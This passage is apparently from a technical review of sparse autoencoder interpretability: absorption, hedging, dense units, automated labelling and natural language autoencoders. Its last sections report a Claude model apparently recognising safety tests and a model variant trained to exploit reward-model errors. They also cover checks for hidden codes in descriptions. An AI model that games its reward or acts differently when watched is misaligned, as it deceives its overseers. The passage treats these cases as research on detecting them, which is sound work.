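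The stricter figure seems more informative. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' pairs with a middling cosine, one unit fired on medical words and the other on mathematics and code. Two of their three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs shared their starting weights. If so, independent runs would agree even less. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, got nearly the same matches with nearest neighbours as with the Hungarian algorithm, so the choice between these methods hardly matters. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine, the share of units above 0.7 and the strict count side by side, which makes results easier to compare.

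Rare units explain much of the remaining disagreement, but not all. Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched units fired more often than units present in every run, and the strongest units still contribute to Suvorikova and colleagues' transport cost. Rarity also fits both explanations, since an SAE with too little room would find rare features unreliably, and an SAE that invented units would have few examples to constrain the rare ones.

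The effect of the model on agreement is the least certain. Llama's figure was lower than Pythia's, but its dictionary was four times as large, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less. None of these studies compared a residual stream and an embedding model using the same sizes, sparsity and matching rule.

For a decisive experiment, researchers would train SAEs of many sizes on the residual stream of one language model, with several at each size that differ only in seed. They would also vary the number of active units at each size, compare the SAEs on all three measures of similarity and, most importantly, track individual units. Suppose one run with 16,384 units finds the unit for Supreme Court citations and the others miss it. If the atomic theory is right, every run should find it once the dictionary is large enough and the number of active units is suitable. If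 the unit was an accident of one run, it should still appear in some larger dictionaries and not in others. It would be strong evidence against the theory if units that fired often and strongly affected the output still differed between seeds at every size and sparsity. Researchers could start part of this comparison with the existing Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that differ only in seed.

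## Whether one unit stands for one whole concept

A unit can appear in every training run and still be a poor match for the concept in its label. It may not activate on some examples of the concept, or its direction may include parts of other concepts. Some concepts may need more than one direction, in which case no single unit could match them.

### The unit that skips "short"

In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, unit 6510 fires on words beginning with S. It detects them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that unit 1085, which responds to variants of this one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

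The model still represents the fact that "short" begins with S, but the information now comes from unit 1085. This unit's direction has only about a fifth of unit 6510's cosine similarity with "starts with S", but on "short" it is about five times as active as unit 6510 would normally be. It therefore adds about as much of "starts with S" to the reconstruction as unit 6510 normally would. Chanin and colleagues then prompted the model for the word's first letter. Switching off unit 1085 hurt the answer far more than switching off any other unit, but it had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part of the unit's direction. They call it feature absorption when one unit takes over from another in this way.

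The sparsity penalty rewards it. Let s and w be perpendicular directions of length 1, where s stands for "starts with S" and w for the word "short". On the word "short" the activation is s + w. Two dictionaries can reconstruct it exactly:

| | General unit | Unit for "short" | L1 cost on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Writes s, value 1 | Writes w, value 1 | 2 |
| Merged | Writes s, value 0 | Writes (s + w)/√2, value 1.41 | 1.41 |

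On other words beginning with S, both dictionaries use the general unit with value 1 and have the same loss, so the merged dictionary has the lower loss overall. The general unit only has to learn the encoder weights s − w, which give it a value of 1 on s and 0 on s + w.

Training can reach the merged dictionary in small steps, because each step lowers the sparsity penalty. If the unit for "short" absorbs a fraction δ of s, the penalty on "short" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 when δ is 0 to 1.62 when δ is one half and 1.41 when δ is 1. The proof in *A is for Absorption* leaves out the length of the merged direction, so its penalty falls further, from 2 to 1. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but merging frees one of its k places for another unit.

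The incentive is strongest when one concept implies the other, as when "short" implies "starts with S". In an experiment on artificial data where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general unit still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

Someone who looks only at the texts on which unit 6510 fires will not see the cases it misses. To find them, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations, for each letter. They looked for tokens on which the probe was right but none of the SAE's units for that letter fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other unit had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed partly in the probe's direction.

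Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases in which several units together replace the general unit or the general unit still fires weakly. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to a later token. First letters are a convenient but unusual test, as every word has exactly one and nobody disputes what it is. The rate for a vaguer concept such as deception could be quite different.

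### Designs that keep the general unit

Matryoshka SAEs, whose smaller portions must each reconstruct the activation alone, greatly reduce absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 units and an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also used an average of one unit to represent each letter, while the ordinary SAE used three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

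*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each unit below the top level has a parent and can fire only when the parent fires, so a unit for "short" placed under a unit for S could not fire in place of the S unit. The difficulty is placing units under the right parents, so during training the method periodically moves dead units to parents with more error left to explain. On GPT-2 Small, absorption was about as low as with Matryoshka SAEs and lower than with TopK SAEs, but the rigid structure left many units dead.

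They also tested SAEs based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses units one at a time. These SAEs reconstructed activations most accurately but had more absorption than TopK SAEs, so more accurate reconstruction does not necessarily mean a better dictionary.

Two units firing together turned out to be poor evidence that one unit's concept is a kind of the other's. One unit responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active whenever a unit for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. A test based only on firing would classify political parties as a kind of time. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the direction of the parent unit, the one for the broader concept, to point towards the child unit's concept.

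### Too few units

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but has a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) starts with an SAE that has a single unit. In one example, feature p occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with a perpendicular feature c on another 10%. Feature c never occurs without p.

Suppose the unit uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder. If that direction is exactly p, the unit misses c completely and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the direction about 17 degrees towards c lowers the average to 0.07, because the error rises slightly on inputs that contain only p but falls by more on inputs that contain both. The unit with the lower squared error therefore stands for "p and a bit of c".

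This is hedging, and any correlation between features can cause it. If c is more common when p is absent, the unit takes on a negative amount of c. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging when two features merely tend to occur together. It doesn't help when c implies p or when the features tend not to occur together, because the mixing then doesn't make the unit fire more often.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
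|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared error |
| Units for the two concepts | Both exist | One is missing |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More of it | Less of it |
| Relation needed | One concept implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation |

SAEs trained on real models almost certainly have too few units, since even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked units for many things the model had learned. To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old unit had partly represented a concept that lacked its own unit, the old unit's direction should change once that concept has one. They compared how much the old units changed along the new units' directions with how much they changed along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 units or fewer, but still present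 at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

In one case, a single added unit came to respond to stylesheet files in web pages. The old unit that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that links a page to such files. The old unit had presumably been representing part of the stylesheet concept.

Hedging also limits how well Matryoshka SAEs fix absorption. The smallest portion of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, so its general units pick up pieces of more specific concepts. Absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general unit's encoder, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two effects by giving the smaller portions less weight in the loss. With each portion weighted at about three-quarters of the next larger one, the SAE did better on several tests than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. They doubt that one set of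 weights can suit every unit.

### Too few active at once

An SAE with plenty of units can still mix concepts within a unit if it is allowed to use too few units on each token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial data from 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every unit was a mixture. At an L0 of 18, some units were mixtures, but many were still correct.

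If code and brackets often occur together but the SAE has room for only one of them on a token, the average error is smaller when the unit for code also writes some of the bracket direction. A unit can pick up a negative piece of an unrelated concept in the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a unit for French poetry that contains a little "minus Harry Potter".

The SAE learns these mixtures because they reduce its training error. With five units active, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the 50 correct directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so an SAE that starts with the right directions will drift away from them. In their experiments, starting with a high L0 and lowering it to 11 worked, but an SAE that started with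 too low an L0 never fully recovered.

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and prefer the more accurate one. If that L0 is below the right value, researchers using this rule would reject a perfect dictionary.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Units that contain pieces of the same concepts should have more similar decoder directions, which raises this average. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. The units were also most useful for a set of more than 100 classification tasks at around that L0.

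Many published SAEs, including those in Gemma Scope 2 and *Qwen-Scope*, have an L0 below 200. If about 200 is right for those models too, many of their units mix several concepts. But the estimate is more useful for ruling out low values than for picking the best one, because the curve for one layer of Gemma is nearly flat above 200. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some units seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs worked better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, possibly because each JumpReLU unit has its own threshold.

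The argument also assumes that the model has a definite set of features, each with a direction, because otherwise there is no true L0 to find.

### Concepts on a circle

The days of the week are the best-known example of a concept that one direction cannot represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to search for multidimensional representations and found the days and the months arranged in circles. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months. On an evenly spaced circle of radius 1, each day is about 51 degrees from the next, and counting forward two days means turning about 103 degrees. A single direction loses this structure, because a direction pointing at Monday gives the same reading, 0.62, for both Tuesday and Sunday.

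*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can cover such a circle. (A manifold here is a curve or surface on which the values of a concept lie.) The SAE can use a few units that together span the plane, like the three directions 120 degrees apart in the previous section. The same few units then represent every day of the week, but none of them means anything alone. The SAE can also use units that each respond to one stretch of the circle, like the invented units for digits, whose labels did not suggest a circle.

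In artificial data with known manifolds, the compact solution was most common when about four units were active. When fewer were active, unrelated units shared pieces of each manifold. When more were active, many redundant units fired at each point and became less specific. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs on real models tend towards an untidy mixture of spanning and tiling. They suggest this could explain why steering with one unit often works badly, since moving an activation in a straight line soon takes it off a curved manifold.

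Having a separate unit for each weekday, though, may be less misleading than the circle suggests. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps, starting at layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states.

They also looked for something that might occupy the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circle represents time continuously, so that late on Monday would lie slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event, while moving it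 in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours.

Bhalla and colleagues saw smoother changes when they moved activations from one day of the week to the next. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference, because Gupta and colleagues also got smoother results when they intervened near the output. If the model treats the days as seven states, seven units could represent them well, but those units would still omit the order of the days, which the model needs for its arithmetic.

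### Spending the dictionary on one curve

A truly continuous concept has no natural number of units, and this could waste much of a dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating N units among features:

```
minimise    p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + ...
subject to  n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + ... = N
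```

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of units it gets, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains. Features are ranked by frequency, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i^(1+α). An ordinary feature needs only one unit, and a second does not reduce its loss. If all features are like this, N units cover the N most common ones. But for a feature manifold, each further unit may reduce the loss a little, with L(n) proportional to 1/n^β.

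Suppose the most common feature is a manifold with β = 0.1, all the others are ordinary, and α = 0.5. When the manifold has n units, another is worth about 0.1/n^1.1, while the first unit for feature i is worth 1/i^1.5, both in multiples of p₁. The dictionary divides where these values are equal, so the SAE covers about 740 other features when the manifold has 1,000 units, but only about 117,000 when it has a million.

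The waste grows this way when β is less than α, that is, when extra units on the manifold lose their value more slowly than features become rare. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million features. When β is greater than α, most extra units go to new features and the manifold does little harm.

Nobody has measured α and β for a real language model. On an artificial circle, Michaud and colleagues' SAEs kept improving as they grew to dozens of units, but they stopped improving early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. Real representations may well vary in strength like this, in which case the problem could be minor. The model that uses α and β also assumes that each unit serves only one feature, which isn't true when absorption or hedging occurs.

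### Units that are nearly always on

Some units fire on a tenth of all tokens, or even half. Many researchers have suspected that these dense units are artifacts of training, because it is hard to think of a concept that would be present that often. McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 with a penalty that removed dense units.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense units come from the training method alone. They took the dense units of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the directions these units spanned from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense units. When they instead deleted the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary units, the new SAE still had plenty of dense units. If the training method alone produced dense units, they should have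 returned in both cases. Training for longer also didn't get rid of the dense units.

Most of the densest units come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE unit's activation cannot be negative, so the dictionary needs two units to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Such a pair describes one line through the residual stream, and one unit or the other will naturally be active much of the time.

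Sun and colleagues sorted the dense units they could explain into six types:

| Type | What the unit's activity or effect relates to |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence |
| Context-binding | The topic of the current passage, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | A part of the stream with little direct effect on the next token; some of these units affect how certain the model's predictions are |
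| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most, with no obvious meaning |

Several of these are things a language model would always need to track. For example, the length of the sentence so far helps predict a full stop. The combined activity of one pair of nullspace units closely followed the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and deleting the pair's direction made the predictions more certain.

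The context-binding units are the hardest to label. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with each unit and asked a judge model which unit's examples the resulting text resembled. For this pair, the judge was unsure in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The units may mark whichever topic is current, though they could also have a fixed meaning too abstract for anyone to recognise.

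The retraining experiment is good evidence that the stream contains signals that are active most of the time, but weaker evidence about individual dense units. Because many of these units fire together, an SAE could describe the same signals with a different set of directions, and the model itself might use yet another set. Sun and colleagues accept this. They suspect that some dense units are noisy sums of sparse features, and they explained fewer than half of the dense units they found. Still, if they are right about the signals, the penalty in Gemma Scope 2 removes the dense units but not the signals, so the SAE must spread that information over other units or leave it in the reconstruction error.

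### What better training could repair

Hedging and the errors caused by a badly chosen L0 result from poor settings. In artificial data, a dictionary with enough units and the right number of them active recovers correlated features correctly. Absorption is harder to fix, because it appears even when the SAE has exactly one unit for each true feature. Removing it requires a different objective, and the Matryoshka results suggest that such a change can largely succeed. In all three cases the concept has a direction that the SAE has failed to isolate, so the failures are evidence against particular dictionaries more than against the idea that features are directions.

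Dense units challenge the assumption that signals are sparse. A unit that tracks position in a sentence may match a single direction, but an SAE trained for sparsity is a poor tool for finding such a dense signal. Context-binding units are a more serious problem, because a direction whose meaning changes with the text has no single correct label.

No choice of size, sparsity or penalty can make one direction represent a circle, so the remedy is to interpret groups of units together. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each unit is on or off, then fit an Ising model, a model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of units is linked after accounting for the others. Units that cover different parts of a curve rarely fire together, so the method looks for pairs that fire together unusually rarely as well as pairs that fire together unusually often. In the artificial data, the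 resulting groups matched the true manifolds, and on language models the method recovered known examples and found new ones. Comparing the units' directions, as earlier work did, can miss such groups, because two units on opposite sides of the same circle point in opposite directions.

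## Whether the labels are accurate

Each SAE unit also needs its own label, and a label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge unit" is a testable claim. A wrong label can mislead people even if the unit matches a feature perfectly. Templeton and colleagues tested four labels closely with their 0 to 3 scale. Nobody can do this by hand for a dictionary of 16 million units, so language models write nearly all labels and also check them.

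### Writing and scoring a label

OpenAI researchers developed the usual procedure in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, and Cunningham and colleagues soon applied it to SAE units. It has three steps:

1. Run text through the language model and the SAE, and collect passages in which the unit fires.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what the unit responds to.
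3. Give only the description to a language model and test how well it predicts the unit's activity on other passages.

The common scores differ in what the model has to predict in the third step. In **simulation**, it predicts the unit's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so a useless label should score about 0. Suppose a unit has the values 0, 0, 4, 0 and 2 on five tokens. Predicting 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0 scores 0.88, because the highest prediction is on the strongest token and only the weaker one is missed. Predicting 0, 0, 0, 5 and 0 scores −0.38.

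In **detection**, the judging model predicts only whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools for labelling, takes passages from across the range of the unit's activity, adds 20 random passages in which the unit is off, and shows the judging model five passages at a time. Detection takes less text than simulation, and smaller models can do it reliably.

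**Fuzzing** also tests whether the label identifies where in the passage the unit fires. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and has to decide whether those tokens are the ones that activated the unit. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

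### Five labels

Cunningham and colleagues give the labels and simulation scores of the first five units in a dictionary for layer 1 of the residual stream. The order of the units is arbitrary, so these five were not chosen for having good labels or scores.

| Unit | GPT-4's label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| 1 | Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
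| 2 | The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| 3 | The number "5" and, less strongly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| 4 | Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The label for unit 2 is specific enough to check, and it predicts the unit's activations fairly well. The label for unit 1 could apply to almost any verb, and the predictions based on it were slightly worse than guessing. The label for unit 4 sounds as sensible as the one for unit 2 but is much less predictive. The score doesn't show whether the label is wrong, the unit responds to a mixture of things, or GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good label.

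Unit 3 has the highest score even though it seems to respond to both a number and people's names. A label that accurately describes a mixture can score well, so a high score doesn't show that a unit has only one meaning.

### Errors in the labels

Language models often label a unit from the few passages on which it fired most strongly. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label 36,864 units of an SAE trained on MLP activations, using the 16 strongest passages for each unit. One label describes "yaml" and other computing terms, the "M" in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal" as short identifier-like tokens, which is too broad to predict much. At least six other labels describe symbols that mark menus or list items, without making clear how the units differ.

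Another label describes tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". Marcílio-Jr and Eler had put double angle brackets around tokens to show GPT-5 mini where the unit fired, so this label probably describes their own marks.

A label based only on the passages where a unit fires most strongly can also be too narrow. The Golden Gate Bridge unit fires weakly on other bridges, which are unlikely to appear among its 16 strongest passages. Testing the label on random text may not reveal the omission. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a unit that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles. If the label mentions only Socrates, and no test passage mentions Socrates or Los Angeles, the label gets a perfect score because it correctly predicts that the unit won't fire on any of them.

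Fuzzing can also give high scores to labels with obvious faults. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show labels, scores and example passages for randomly chosen units from SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-6.9B. Four of them are:

| Label, shortened | What the examples have in common | Fuzzing score |
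|---|---|---|
| The colour "black" | The word "Black", as in "Black Panthers" and "Black America" | 0.99 |
| Words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition or return | The letters "Kre" in names such as Kreiger | 0.96 |
| Numbers used as identifiers in formal and technical documents | Numbers in European addresses | 0.96 |
| Fragments of words, often function words, prefixes or suffixes | The company name Procter & Gamble | 0.71 |

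Each unit has only a few examples, so the units may also respond to other things. Even so, the first three labels seem to misdescribe their units and still score very well. The judge only has to pick a mark around "Kre" as a better fit for the label than a mark around an unrelated word, and it can do this even though the unit has nothing to do with repetition. Only the label that misses Procter & Gamble loses many points.

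### What triggers a unit and what it does

A label based on the passages that activate a unit may not describe the unit's effect on the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found a unit that fires on apostrophes and helps the model predict a following "s", so "apostrophes" and "the next token is probably 's'" are both accurate labels. GPT-4 was given only data on where the unit fired, which is not evidence for the second label.

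To write an output-based label, researchers can change the unit's value and list the tokens that become more or less likely. In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that output-based labels described a unit's effect better than input-based ones, and that combining the two worked best for predicting both when a unit fires and what it does.

The difference between what activates a unit and what the unit does to the output matters for steering. In 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov scored each unit on how well it captured a pattern in the input and, separately, on its effect on the output. Few units scored highly on both. Excluding units with weak effects made steering two to three times as successful, so some steering failures may come from choosing units by the text that activates them. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a unit's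 connections to later parts of the model also predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

Two units with different triggers can have nearly the same effect, which labels based only on their triggers would not reveal. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one unit that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two rarely fire together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither unit was active. The first direction made the token "aim" more likely in 15 prompts, and the second did so in 16.

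### Labels for random networks

If label scores measured what a language model has learned, they should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs, with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 64, on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
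- a model whose weights were all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings
- a control, which was the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appeared

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 random units from each SAE. Average fuzzing scores were similar for the random and trained models, while the control scored at about chance level.

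Heap and colleagues also give scores for individual units in Pythia-6.9B, two chosen at random from each layer studied. For layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, the ten units average 0.92 in the trained model, 0.83 in the random model with trained embeddings, and 0.51 in the control. Ten units are too few to measure the difference between the trained and random models precisely, but their scores overlap considerably, ranging from 0.80 to 0.99 in the trained model and from 0.62 to 0.97 in the random one.

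Many of the random models' units fire on a single word, which makes them easy to label. One in layer 16 fires on "record", and its label scores 0.97. A random network has learned nothing about records, but it still gives the word a recognisable vector, so an SAE can form a unit for it. In the control, a word's vector is different each time, so the SAE cannot form such a unit.

Sparse structure in the embeddings can also survive random layers. Suppose an embedding is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of coefficients, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions are now the columns of WD, but z is unchanged and therefore just as sparse. In experiments with simple networks, Heap and colleagues found that random layers could also make their input look sparser. They don't know which effect matters more in transformers.

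The units from trained and random models differed in complexity, which the average label score did not show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained models had units that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

One response in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* was that the results were valid but partly due to the labelling method. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average label scores aren't enough to show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra. Other tests can distinguish SAEs trained on trained models from those trained on randomly initialized ones, such as Gerasimov and colleagues' check of which units reappear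 across seeds.

The label for the "record" unit may be accurate even though the model has learned nothing about the word. Label scores are also a poor measure of the SAE's quality. When Heap and colleagues used an expansion factor of 2 and k = 4, the SAEs reconstructed activations much worse, but their label scores hardly changed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar result for SAEs with partly random units, which scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

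### The most active units

An average label score gives every unit the same weight, although some contribute much more than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang argue that this hides faults in the units that contribute most. They want a dictionary to be a set of "atomic interpretable units" that match concepts one to one. They also want it to cover all the relevant concepts, have no dead units and use only a few units per input.

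A unit's dominance is its share of the total activity on a token. If a unit has a value of 6 and the values of all active units add up to 20, its dominance is 0.3. In the typical SAE studied, the ten units that fired most often, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of all activity.

Zhang and Wang also designed a harder test for labels. The judge sees three passages, on which the unit's activity was low, medium and high, and must rank them by activity using only the label. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. To check the test, Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial units and wrote a correct label for each, along with a false one that swapped medium and high activity. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 units. Fuzzing-style tests, which depend on whether a unit fires but not how strongly, scored it higher for at most 22.

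They then applied the ranking test to more than 28,000 units from over 600 SAEs. Labels for the most dominant quarter of units gave the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference was small, but it appeared in about two-thirds of the SAEs and remained when they compared units that fired equally often. It was largest for BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at 5 to 6 percentage points. JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference.

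Zhang and Wang interpret the lower scores as a sign of hidden polysemanticity, but a unit with a single meaning, such as one that tracks position in a paragraph, can also be hard to describe. Their experiments on artificial data avoid this problem because the true concepts are known. In those experiments too, the dominant units were more likely to fire on more than one concept.

Dominant units were also more redundant. In the typical SAE, a unit in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active unit, where near-duplicates are units whose decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. The units for "the" and "whose" are one such pair. When several units write nearly the same direction in different contexts, Zhang and Wang call it feature sharding. Labels that accurately describe each unit's context would not reveal that the units share a direction.

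### A written description in place of the units

Another approach avoids labelling units by replacing the list of units with text. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which they developed at Anthropic. Like an SAE, it reconstructs an activation, but the information in between has to take the form of a written description:

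```
activation h
    |
verbaliser: a language model that turns h into text
    |
description, under 500 tokens
    |
reconstructor: a language model that turns the text into a vector
    |
reconstruction ĥ
```

Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and it generates a description of the activation in four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, applies a learned linear map to its own activation at the last token, and adds a constant vector to produce ĥ.

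Training starts with examples, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and describes what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. At this stage, an NLA typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance.

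The two parts then train together. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those that led to a smaller squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to bring ĥ closer to h. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its earlier style. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

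The squared error can be low even if the descriptions are false or unreadable. In some early runs without the initial examples, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The readable style therefore comes from the examples and the penalty, and some of the claims about the model's internal state may come from them too.

### Tests of the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked whether the descriptions carried information between the two parts in a private code. Translating the descriptions into French, paraphrasing them or reordering their points made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

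The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation made the model use the new rhyme about half the time.

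In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They could confirm the hypothesis from these examples without relying on the NLA.

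Claims about what a model believes are harder to confirm. The descriptions often indicated that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, even when it hadn't written this. They did so more often for safety tests than for ordinary conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that an activation representing only an artificial style of prompt would produce the same pattern. The experiments show that something in the activation tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

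Šekrst and Geld also argue that a good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the activation, but not that it explains the activation correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this difference on a published NLA. The reconstructor ranked the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is hard to distinguish from guessing.

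Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often invented details about the text, such as a Korean historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

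Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, later made the descriptions' claims substantially more accurate. They added a short final stage of training on Qwen3-8B in which a judging model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, since a vague claim is less likely to be false.

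Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction can make an NLA less useful. After the first 100 training steps, the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model was solving a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. The extra training may have replaced this information with details that helped more with reconstruction.

### Compared with a fixed dictionary

An NLA can describe something that has no unit in an SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. This version had learned, for example, to add chocolate to recipes because its training text included the claim that reward models give such recipes higher scores. The SAE had a unit for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting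 reward models. Agents with an NLA could identify this idea without access to the training data, while the SAE did not reliably help.

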